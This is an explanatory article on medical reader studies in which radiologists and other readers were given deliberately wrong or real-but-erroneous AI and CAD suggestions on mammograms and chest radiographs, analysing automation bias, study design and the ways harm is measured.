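# Reader studies with deliberately wrong AI suggestions in radiology and dermatology

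## How a reader study with wrong AI suggestions works

A reader study is an experiment in which several people interpret the same set of medical images and researchers score their answers against the known correct ones. Researchers use these studies to compare scanners, to compare doctors and, increasingly, to test whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes doctors better at reading images. In a small branch of this work, they study the effect of AI errors by knowingly giving readers wrong AI advice on some of the images and recording how the readers respond. The readers may be radiologists (doctors who interpret scans), dermatologists, other clinicians or people with no medical training. The AI may be a commercial product or invented for the study.

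### The three reading tasks

Much of this research concerns the mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists look for masses, tiny calcium deposits and distorted tissue, then rate how suspicious the image is using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means a normal breast, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 one that is very likely cancer. Category 0 means the images are not sufficient for a verdict, and 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer. Doctors use the category to choose the next step, although RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out that it is not a diagnosis. Category 3 usually means another look in some months and category 4 usually means a biopsy, so advice that is off by one category can change the patient's care. Some experiments do not use the scale and ask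 only whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The reader's answer is often a decision about what to do next. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists reading chest X-rays whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, yes or no. On a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap and can hide a small tumour.

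Skin images are photographs, many of them taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reduces surface glare. The reader usually picks a diagnosis from a list that includes options such as melanoma, ordinary mole and basal cell carcinoma, so a suggestion can be wrong in more than one way. Calling a melanoma a mole is dangerous, but mistaking one harmless growth for another may not harm the patient.

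When the answer is yes or no, researchers measure accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that readers call diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call healthy. Bernstein's team quotes a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89 for AI on chest radiographs, so the software misses disease in 13 of every 100 diseased patients and reports it in 11 of every 100 healthy ones. A false-negative suggestion misses disease that is present, and a false-positive suggestion reports disease that is absent.

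### Where the correct answers come from

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under the microscope, is the most reliable way to establish whether a patient has cancer. All the cancers in Bernstein's set had one, along with a CT scan within two weeks of the radiograph, and the healthy patients had a CT scan that showed no nodule. Doctors do not biopsy healthy breasts, so mammography researchers check whether cancer is diagnosed later. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, looked women up in a regional cancer registry and counted a mammogram as a cancer case if a diagnosis followed within two years. A tumour diagnosed twenty months later therefore counts as a miss even if nobody could have seen it on the image, which makes sensitivity lower than it would be with a shorter follow-up.

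In some studies, experts decide what the correct answer is. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues studied twenty scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Two senior specialists judged the scans independently and agreed on every one, but only one patient had undergone the more invasive test that counts as the gold standard. "Correct" therefore meant agreeing with the two specialists. Part of the BI-RADS scale has the same weakness, because a biopsy can't show whether an image deserved a 3 or a 4. Photographs of harmless-looking skin lesions have it too, because doctors seldom remove these lesions for testing.

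### Automation bias, and why averages conceal it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, describe it as favouring the decisions of AI systems over human ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it can cause. The reader may overlook something because the system did not flag it, which is an omission error, or adopt a wrong output, which is a commission error.

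The bias often does not show up as worse overall performance. In the aneurysm study, commercial software raised readers' sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.97 and left their average specificity at 0.79. But trainees' specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, while that of more experienced readers rose. With three readers in each group, none of these specificity changes was statistically significant. The effect was easier to see when Kim and colleagues looked only at the places where the software had falsely reported an aneurysm. Trainees rated 63.3% of these as certainly clear without AI, but only 23.3% with it.

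Even when the average falls, it can hide most of the changes in readers' answers. Al-Bazzaz's readers found 23 fewer cancers out of 379 when they used AI, because they missed 39 that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed.

Cancer is rare in screening, so an ordinary set of mammograms contains few cancers for the software to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial in which radiologists found between 5.0 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If software missed, say, one cancer in five, a thousand ordinary mammograms would yield one or two false-negative suggestions, too few to study how radiologists respond to them. Researchers therefore add errors to the test set, either by writing wrong advice on purpose or by searching the archives for cases that the software itself got wrong.

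### The design choices

An experimenter who invents the AI's suggestions has full control over them. For Bernstein's study, a chest radiologist on the team wrote "normal" or "abnormal" for each of 90 radiographs and chose which 12 labels would be wrong, eight of them false positives and four false negatives. But a person may put an error where no real program would make one. Using a real program's errors avoids this problem, but the cases it gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used 60 mammograms, 28 of which a commercial program had misjudged. For the healthy women the program had wrongly flagged, the ten readers' specificity was 21% before they saw any AI output. A compromise is to alter real output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan shifted 30% of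 a real system's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

The share of wrong advice ranges from 13% in Bernstein's study to 47% in Taib's. Readers who see many errors may stop trusting the software, and the experiment would then understate the bias of readers whose software is nearly always right. Some teams counter this by building trust at the start. Kim's readers, for example, first saw five sample cases, all correctly detected by the software. But when a study includes few errors, its results for wrong advice depend on a small number of images. Bernstein's figures for false-negative suggestions come from four radiographs and five readers, or 20 readings per condition.

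Disease is also far more common in test sets than in clinics, and this changes how people read images. The original screening radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in Al-Bazzaz's set, at a specificity of 98%. The study's readers, working without AI on a list that was half cancer, found 81% at a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that their readers gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to call a case suspicious. That is plausible, but these were different radiologists, and they lacked the patient histories that the original ones had. Whatever the cause, comparisons between conditions within such a set are more reliable than its absolute error rates, which do not carry over to screening.

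Studies also differ in when the advice appears. In the aneurysm study, readers had to inspect the AI's marks before they saw the plain scan. In Al-Bazzaz's study, the advice was shown beside the image throughout. Other studies show the advice after the reader has committed to an answer, so the experimenter can directly observe any change of mind. Pesapane's group tested advice both before and after a first answer in the same experiment.

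Most of these teams had the same people read with and without AI, so that differences in skill between groups could not be mistaken for an effect of the advice. Because readers may remember an image, experimenters leave a gap between sessions, which was six weeks in Taib's study and nearly four months on average in Bernstein's. The order of the sessions can also affect the results. Bernstein's radiologists always did the unaided session first, so practice could have affected their later readings. Kim's radiologists read half the cases with AI and half without in each session, and the halves were swapped between sessions. Giving each condition its own readers avoids both memory and order effects, but it takes many more people before the groups can count as equal.

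Readers' beliefs about the AI are also part of the experiment. Bernstein's team told its readers that the study compared several AI programs, each with an "area under the curve" above 0.85. This common score for diagnostic tests is the chance that the program ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The invented AI's score was in fact above 0.85. One of the six radiologists realized the story was false, and the team excluded that radiologist's readings from the analysis. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) made belief the variable by priming readers' attitudes towards the AI and, in a separate experiment, changing how much explanatory information came with each suggestion.

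What a study scores can determine whether it finds harm. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. Their BI-RADS accuracy did not fall significantly, but the accuracy of their management plans did. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, their plan still followed the wrong estimate.

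### Three measures of harm

Reports of these experiments tend to give one main number for the harm that wrong advice does, but that number can be any of three easily confused measures.

The right-wrong gap is accuracy on cases with right advice minus accuracy on cases with wrong advice. The loss against unaided reading is accuracy without AI minus accuracy with wrong advice, on the same cases. The rate of switches to error is the share of correct first answers that readers change to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

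In a hypothetical study, radiologists make 100 readings. For each one, they first answer without help, then see AI advice and answer again. The advice is right in 60 readings and wrong in 40.

| | Readings | Correct unaided | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 60 | 42 (70%) | 54 (90%) |
| Wrong advice | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 74 (74%) |

In the row with wrong advice, 10 of the 28 correct first answers become errors and 2 of the 12 wrong ones are corrected, leaving 20 correct answers. The right-wrong gap is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points, and the loss against unaided reading is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The rate of switches to error is 10 in 28, or 36%. Overall accuracy still rises by four points, so someone who looked only at the bottom row would miss the loss caused by wrong advice.

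The 40-point gap is twice the loss caused by wrong advice. Right advice raised readers' accuracy from 70% unaided to 90%, and wrong advice lowered it from 70% to 50%, so the gap combines a 20-point gain with a 20-point loss. The gap also includes any effect of a difference in difficulty between the two groups of cases. If the 40 cases with wrong advice had been harder, so that readers scored 60% on them unaided and still 50% with the advice, the gap would still be 40 points but the loss would be only 10.

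This matters because some studies can supply only the gap. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, compared readings under right and wrong advice but had no unaided condition. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. An unaided figure is also needed to calculate the break-even error rate, the share of wrong advice at which the losses cancel the gains.

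The error rate without AI can change how a study's results should be interpreted. For the eight planted false positives in Bernstein's study, the radiologists already wanted a follow-up scan in 51.4% of their readings of those healthy patients before any AI was introduced, so the false alarms on these images can't all be attributed to the AI.

Switches to error come closest to what people mean by automation bias, because the reader had the right answer and gave it up. Their rate depends on the denominator, and published rates do not all use the same one. The ten switches in the example are 36% of the correct first answers, 25% of the readings with wrong advice and 10% of all readings. In the figures AuntMinnieEurope gives, Pesapane's group divided by all 180 readings in which altered advice followed a first answer, including any in which that answer was already wrong, so the reader could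 not switch to error.

Another problem is that switches can happen by chance. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counts a switch only when the unaided answer is correct and both the AI's answer and the aided answer are wrong. Rosbach and colleagues used this rule and found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. But the experts made their unaided and aided estimates two weeks apart, and people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer, so some of those switches would presumably have happened without the AI.

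A switch also doesn't show how carefully the reader checked, and the definition of automation bias depends on that. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees who changed a BI-RADS category after seeing AI output said that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, while others said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes to study the checking itself.

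## Mammograms on which the software itself was wrong

The experiment by Taib and colleagues has a close predecessor from the early 2000s, when British researchers were testing computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast screening. This older kind of software marked spots on a mammogram that might be abnormal, so that the reader would not overlook them. The reader still had to judge each mark, or prompt. In both experiments the wrong advice came from a real program's own errors, whereas Dratsch's readers saw advice from a simulated system, as Sánchez points out.

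### Cancers that computer-aided detection left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied the program R2 ImageChecker. An earlier evaluation had put its sensitivity at around 90%, but it placed an average of two prompts on each case, so readers had to dismiss many of them. In a British trial, 50 readers had already interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the program, and the prompts had made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. The program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few for Alberdi and his colleagues, who wanted to know how likely a person is to miss a cancer when the software has missed it too.

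They therefore put together a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty were cancers. The program had marked ten of these correctly, put prompts only in the wrong places on eleven, and put none on the other nine. Twenty of the trial's readers went through the set, looking at the films on a light box and the program's prompts on a paper printout. Twelve were radiologists and most of the others were radiographers, who normally take the X-rays but can train to read them. Nobody told them that the program would do much worse than before.

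These readers found only 52% of the cancers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the program had misled them or the cancers were hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to read the same set without the program. Those readers found 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group of cases.

| Cases | Number | 20 readers with CAD | 19 other readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
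| Cancers, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference, 25 percentage points, is on the cancers with no prompts. Six experienced readers looked at all 30 again, knowing where each tumour was, and from their comments the team concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Without those six cancers, the readers with CAD found 33% of the unmarked cancers and the readers without it found 54%, still a difference of 21 points.

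However, the comparison is between different people, and the researchers could not assign readers at random because they added the second group afterwards. Only six of the 19 readers without CAD were radiologists. The groups may also have differed in their general willingness to recall women for more tests. In the table, the readers with CAD found fewer of the cancers that the program had marked correctly, and they gave fewer false alarms. Neither the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers nor the overall difference in specificity was statistically significant, but a group that was more reluctant to recall would produce this pattern. If that reluctance lowered detection by nine points for every kind of cancer, about 16 of the 25 points would be left to attribute to the missing prompts. This calculation is rough, since reluctance probably matters more for faint cancers than for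 obvious ones. Because nobody read the set both with and without CAD, the study can't show how often readers switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways a missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may search an unmarked mammogram less carefully and never notice the tumour. Or they may notice something ambiguous and take the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall the woman. Readers who do this are using the program for diagnosis, although its makers designed it only for detection. Their reasoning has some basis, because when a program marks so many healthy breasts, a mammogram without prompts is more likely than most to be normal. The readers with CAD also did better than the others on the unmarked healthy cases.

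The habit depends on the program staying as good as it was. The program missed about 30% of the cancers in the trial's sets but two thirds of those in the new set. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the difference. Four of them thought the program had missed the same share as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

### Which readers the prompts hindered

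Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used data from the original trial. All 50 readers had seen every case both with and without prompts, in randomized order, which avoids the problem of unequal groups. The researchers suspected that the average effect was zero because the prompts helped some readers and hindered others.

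The researchers gave each cancer a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader a skill score, unaided sensitivity plus unaided specificity minus one. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1; these readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill recalls a cancer of a given difficulty, separately for readings with and without prompts. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the software for that combination of reader and cancer.

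The estimates suggested that the prompts helped weaker readers and hindered the strongest, and the researchers checked this against the raw data. Among the 44 readers with a skill score below 0.65, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six best readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), from 40% unaided to about 26% with CAD. CAD had correctly marked only four of these 15 cancers.

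The small gain, across nearly 2,000 readings, amounts to about 32 more cancers recalled, while the large loss, across only 89 readings, amounts to about 13 fewer.

This is weaker evidence than the confidence intervals suggest. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after seeing where the estimated effects changed. They also selected the six best readers by their unaided scores. Top scores are partly luck, so these readers would probably have done somewhat worse on another reading even without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was 0.08, which does not rule out a correlation. The harm also was not clearly concentrated in the cancers with wrong prompts, since neither correctly nor incorrectly prompted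 cancers showed a significant effect when analyzed separately.

Alberdi's and Povyakalo's studies used films on a light box and a program that its manufacturer was already replacing at the time. Their figures therefore can't be carried over to current products, but a missing mark can still reassure a reader. American clinics later adopted CAD at scale, but according to Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that people had assumed.

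### Fourteen cancers that a commercial AI missed

Taib's team tested this with Lunit, a current commercial AI product, on ten readers from England's National Health Service screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Pathology or three years of follow-up had confirmed each diagnosis. In the 60 cases, the AI had missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 healthy women. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers, and only six healthy women were correctly not flagged. All ten readers interpreted the set unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks.

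On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, so the typical reader found five or six cancers instead of ten. On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader cleared five or six of these women instead of three, even though the AI's advice was wrong about all of them.

This loss is measured against unaided reading of the same images and, unlike Alberdi's, compares readers with themselves. It also seems to have been very consistent across readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the falls with the rises. For ten readers, 0.002 is the smallest p-value that the exact form of this test can produce,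 and it occurs only when all ten change in the same direction. If the team applied that form to the readers' scores, every reader found fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it.

### Where the readers looked

When people look at an image, their eyes jump from point to point and rest briefly on each one. Researchers call each rest a fixation. An eye tracker records these movements. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes one that consists of a small camera with two infrared lights, placed in front of the screen. Taib's team measured how many fixations the readers made per second and how long each lasted.

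On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made 0.47 fixations per second unaided and 0.44 with the AI (p = 0.03). Over half a minute, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. The other reported difference is in the average length of a fixation, which fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These measures also leave out much of what the readers' eyes were doing, since one fixation every two seconds, each lasting about half a second, covers only roughly a quarter of the reading time.

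Published accounts disagree about which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports them on the cancers that the AI missed, and Pesapane repeats this when explaining how the AI's output led readers to miss those cancers. The team's own conference abstract reports them on the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. The abstract is right; *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the paper in which the researchers interpret the finding as a "quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts", where FP means false-positive. The only evidence that readers searched less on the missed cancers is therefore about one fewer fixation in half a minute.

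Hall also quotes the researchers as writing that reduced search effort on these cases led to undetected lesions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small change. An average over a whole case also doesn't show whether the reader looked at the tumour, and readers can look straight at a tumour and dismiss it. Eye-tracking studies of mammography have found that about 70% of missed lesions did attract the radiologist's gaze. So Alberdi's second explanation, that readers notice something but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it, remains possible. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to check, for each cancer that a reader found unaided but missed with the AI, whether the reader had looked at it during the reading with the AI.

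In a Dutch-led experiment from 2025, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Half of the women had cancer, far more than in screening, but the researchers had not chosen extra cases that the software got wrong. The AI's advice was mostly good, and with it the radiologists' area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither of these two changes was significant.

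Their gaze also became more concentrated. The radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the region of the lesion with AI and 4.4 seconds without it, while the share of the breast that their fixations covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Reading time hardly changed. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true when the software has marked the cancer, but a cancer it has missed lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the team noted that AI could direct readers' eyes in a way that raises concerns about automation bias. But they did not design the study to measure what happens on missed cancers, so the change in gaze is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for Taib's result.

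The two eye-tracking studies had different results. Taib's team saw no change in fixations when the AI's advice was right, whereas Gommers's readers looked longer at the lesions with an AI that was mostly right. The most likely reason is that the teams measured different things. A reader can make the same number of fixations of the same length and still aim more of them at the marks. Marks on an image also do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer and covered more of the lungs when the images had boxes around suspected lesions than when they did not.

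### How far the loss can be attributed to the AI

All ten of Taib's readers did the unaided round first, so anything else that changed between the rounds could have affected the comparison. The most obvious order effects should have raised sensitivity in the second round, so they don't explain the result. Practice and memory should help on a second reading. Two thirds of the women in the set had cancer, and readers who noticed this should have recalled more women in the second round, as Al-Bazzaz's team suspected its own readers did. Boredom is harder to dismiss, since it could reduce both cancers found and fixations. Randomizing the order, as the British CAD trial did, would have controlled for all of these effects.

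The small number of missed cancers is a more serious limit. With only 14, each one accounts for seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity, and a few unusual tumours could explain much of the 32-point fall. The agreement among the ten readers is good evidence that other readers would respond similarly to these 14 cancers, but much weaker evidence of how readers would respond to a different 14 or to the cancers that another company's software misses. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Alberdi's comparison found a loss on a different set of cancers with a different program, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites laboratory experiments in which inaccurate CAD also made people miss more cancers.

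The 14 cancers have one advantage over Alberdi's, which is that most of them were visible on the image, since Taib's readers had found 71% of them unaided. Alberdi's readers without CAD had found fewer than half of the unmarked cancers, and some of those were probably invisible.

The result also depends on how the software was set up. It gave each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100 and displayed every region that scored 10 or more. With such a low threshold, an unmarked image is strongly reassuring because the software found almost nothing suspicious. A higher threshold would leave more cancers unmarked, but readers who understood the setting would have less reason to trust an unmarked image. The 32-point loss at this threshold therefore can't be used to predict the loss at another.

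Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should prioritize avoiding missed cancers without adding to the number of prompts. Changing the threshold alone can't do this, because lowering it produces more prompts. Prompts also take time. Median reading time in the study was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

Hall reports that the researchers also acknowledge the readers' unfamiliarity with AI as a limitation. This could bias the result in either direction, because newcomers may trust the software too much or may be warier than people who have seen it succeed for years. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes it worse. Alberdi's questionnaires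 support her concern, since some readers who knew their CAD program well did not notice that it was missing twice its usual share of cancers.

### Why the false alarms did not mislead these readers

Readers' specificity on the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged rose by 18 points with its help, though simply following the AI should have lowered it. One reason it didn't fall is that the typical reader, unaided, had already wanted to recall 11 of the 14, so the false alarms could lead that reader to recall only three more. These mammograms evidently looked suspicious to people too, which makes them a poor test of whether a false alarm can lead a reader to recall a woman whose mammogram looks normal.

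Many of the false alarms may have had low scores, which could explain the rise. AuntMinnie reproduces the mammogram of a healthy woman on which the AI had placed three prompts, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something on it for recall unaided, and only two did so with the AI. This counts as a false-positive suggestion in the study because the prompts were visible. But a reader who was worried about a spot might well have been reassured by a score of 35 out of 100.

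The software may also have marked a different spot from the one that worried the reader. If a reader is worried about a shadow in the left breast and the AI marks only something in the right, the reader can dismiss that mark and take the lack of a mark on the left as reassurance. The case counts as a false alarm, but the reader was swayed by the correct part of the output. On this account, sensitivity fell and specificity rose for the same reason, because readers trust the absence of a mark more than its presence. The readers in Alberdi's study behaved much the same way.

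The readers recalled fewer women in the second round in both groups of cases, so they may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone. The cancers that the AI marked correctly are the best check on this, because a general reluctance would lower sensitivity for those too. In Gommers's study, AI support did not make radiologists find fewer cancers overall, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation, but they used different software on different cases.

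Readers may also be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. In many screening programmes two people read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI gave more false alarms to begin with, and final accuracy was 80.8% with an AI first reader, against 85.0% with a human one. False alarms may be easier to correct than missed cancers because they give the second reader a marked spot to examine.

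## Invented AI results in mammogram and chest radiograph readings

Unlike Alberdi's and Taib's teams, three groups planted the errors themselves, so they could put wrong advice on images that most radiologists read correctly. Dratsch's group in Cologne and Pesapane's in Milan used mammograms, while Bernstein's in Rhode Island used chest radiographs. All three report that radiologists often followed the wrong advice. But they used different baselines, and only Bernstein's comparison directly shows how much worse radiologists did with wrong advice than when reading unaided.

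### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues recruited 27 radiologists, of whom 11 were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the three groups had been reading mammograms for an average of 5, 13 and about 130 months. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, which presumably count all their work in radiology. If so, the "inexperienced" readers had on average spent nearly three years in radiology but had only just started reading mammograms.

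The readers assessed 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram, the program showed a suggested BI-RADS category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the AI. The reader then chose a category. The team made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, Sánchez explains, and planted 12 wrong categories among the other 40. The inexperienced readers evidently trusted the product, giving its accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a two.

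The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right-wrong gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On average, inexperienced readers correctly rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and very experienced readers between five and six.

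RSNA, which publishes the journal, wrote in its press release that the radiologists' accuracy "fell" when the suggestion was wrong, but the experiment can't show that they would have rated those mammograms correctly without the AI. It had no unaided condition, and each radiologist saw each mammogram only once, so the high and low accuracy figures come from different mammograms. The abstract also doesn't say that the errors were rotated so that some readers got wrong advice on images where others got right advice. Rotation would have cancelled out differences in difficulty between the two groups of images.

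Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares readers with themselves. This comparison rules out differences in skill between readers as an explanation for the gap, but not differences between mammograms.

Even if the two groups of mammograms were equally hard, the inexperienced readers' 59.9-point gap probably combines a loss from wrong suggestions with a substantial gain from right ones. With right suggestions, people who had been reading mammograms for five months scored within three points of people who had done it for more than ten years, and the likeliest reason is that the suggestions helped them a lot. Without unaided readings, nobody can say how much of the gap is a gain.

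Even without an unaided baseline, the figures show that the very experienced readers could sometimes tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A reader who gives a wrong category after a right suggestion must have rejected it, as must a reader who gives the right category after a wrong suggestion. The very experienced readers therefore rejected 17.7% of the right suggestions and at least 45.5% of the wrong ones. (The second figure is a minimum because a reader could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category.) The inexperienced readers rejected 20.3% of the right suggestions and at least 19.8% of the wrong ones, which is about what one would expect if they accepted four suggestions in five without being able to tell which were right.

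That is far from the ideal Dratsch and colleagues describe. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes them as hoping that radiologists will benefit when the AI has the better answer and ignore it when it is wrong.

The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. The team measured how strongly these suggestions biased the ratings, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

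Readers also became faster as the experiment went on. They may have been getting used to the program or checking its suggestions less. An unaided group reading the same 50 mammograms would have helped separate these explanations.

An unaided condition is not hard to add to this kind of experiment. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) studied how prior diagnostic information that did not come from an AI affects radiologists, and they had mammograms read with and without that information. People lean on advice from many sources, and Dratsch's readers might have followed a colleague's wrong category just as often, but the experiment did not compare the two.

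### Ninety chest radiographs read four times

Bernstein's team had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, first without AI and then three times with it. The radiologists had between one and 14 years of experience, and all are among the paper's authors, although they learned the experiment's real purpose only after it was over. The results exclude the one who saw through the cover story.

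Each session was held over a video call. The experimenter read the AI's result aloud, and the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" also appeared in the corner of the image. The radiologist then said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and how confident they were. They had only the frontal view and no patient history, but the team had told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. To encourage effort, the team also said it would compare their performance with their colleagues', though it never did.

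The labels were the same in all three AI sessions, although the team presented each session as a test of a different program. In one session, the team told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete the result. In the last session, the hospital would again keep the result, and the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on every radiograph it labelled abnormal.

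The table gives the error rates on the 12 radiographs with planted errors, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column of figures gives the share of readings in which a radiologist did not order a CT scan for a patient with cancer, and the second gives the share in which a radiologist ordered one for a healthy patient.

| Session | Missed cancers (4 radiographs) | False alarms (8 radiographs) |
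|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9) | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8) |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1) | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2) |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6) | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8) |

Error rates were 18 to 30 percentage points higher than in unaided reading for the cancers and 29 to 35 points higher for the healthy patients. The paper's abstract calls all of these increases statistically significant, but in its results section the rise in false alarms in the session with boxes just missed the threshold (p = 0.052).

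These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Each session had 20 readings of the four cancers, so a raw error rate would be a multiple of 5%. The estimate of 33.0% corresponds to six or seven misses in 20 readings, and 2.7% to one or none.

The numbers are small, but the wrong AI labels are the most likely reason the radiologists missed more cancers. The tumours were visible, since the radiologists had found nearly all of them unaided. The order of the sessions doesn't explain the result, because practice should have made the later ones better. A change in the radiologists' willingness to order scans would have raised one kind of error and lowered the other, but both false alarms and missed cancers rose on these 12 radiographs. Nor had the radiologists become careless in general, since they were more accurate with AI than without it when the label was right.

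Sensitivity on these cancers fell by 30 percentage points in the session with the largest effect, close to the 32 points that Taib's team found for cancers that real software had missed. The match may well be a coincidence, because one experiment included only four cancers and the other only 14.

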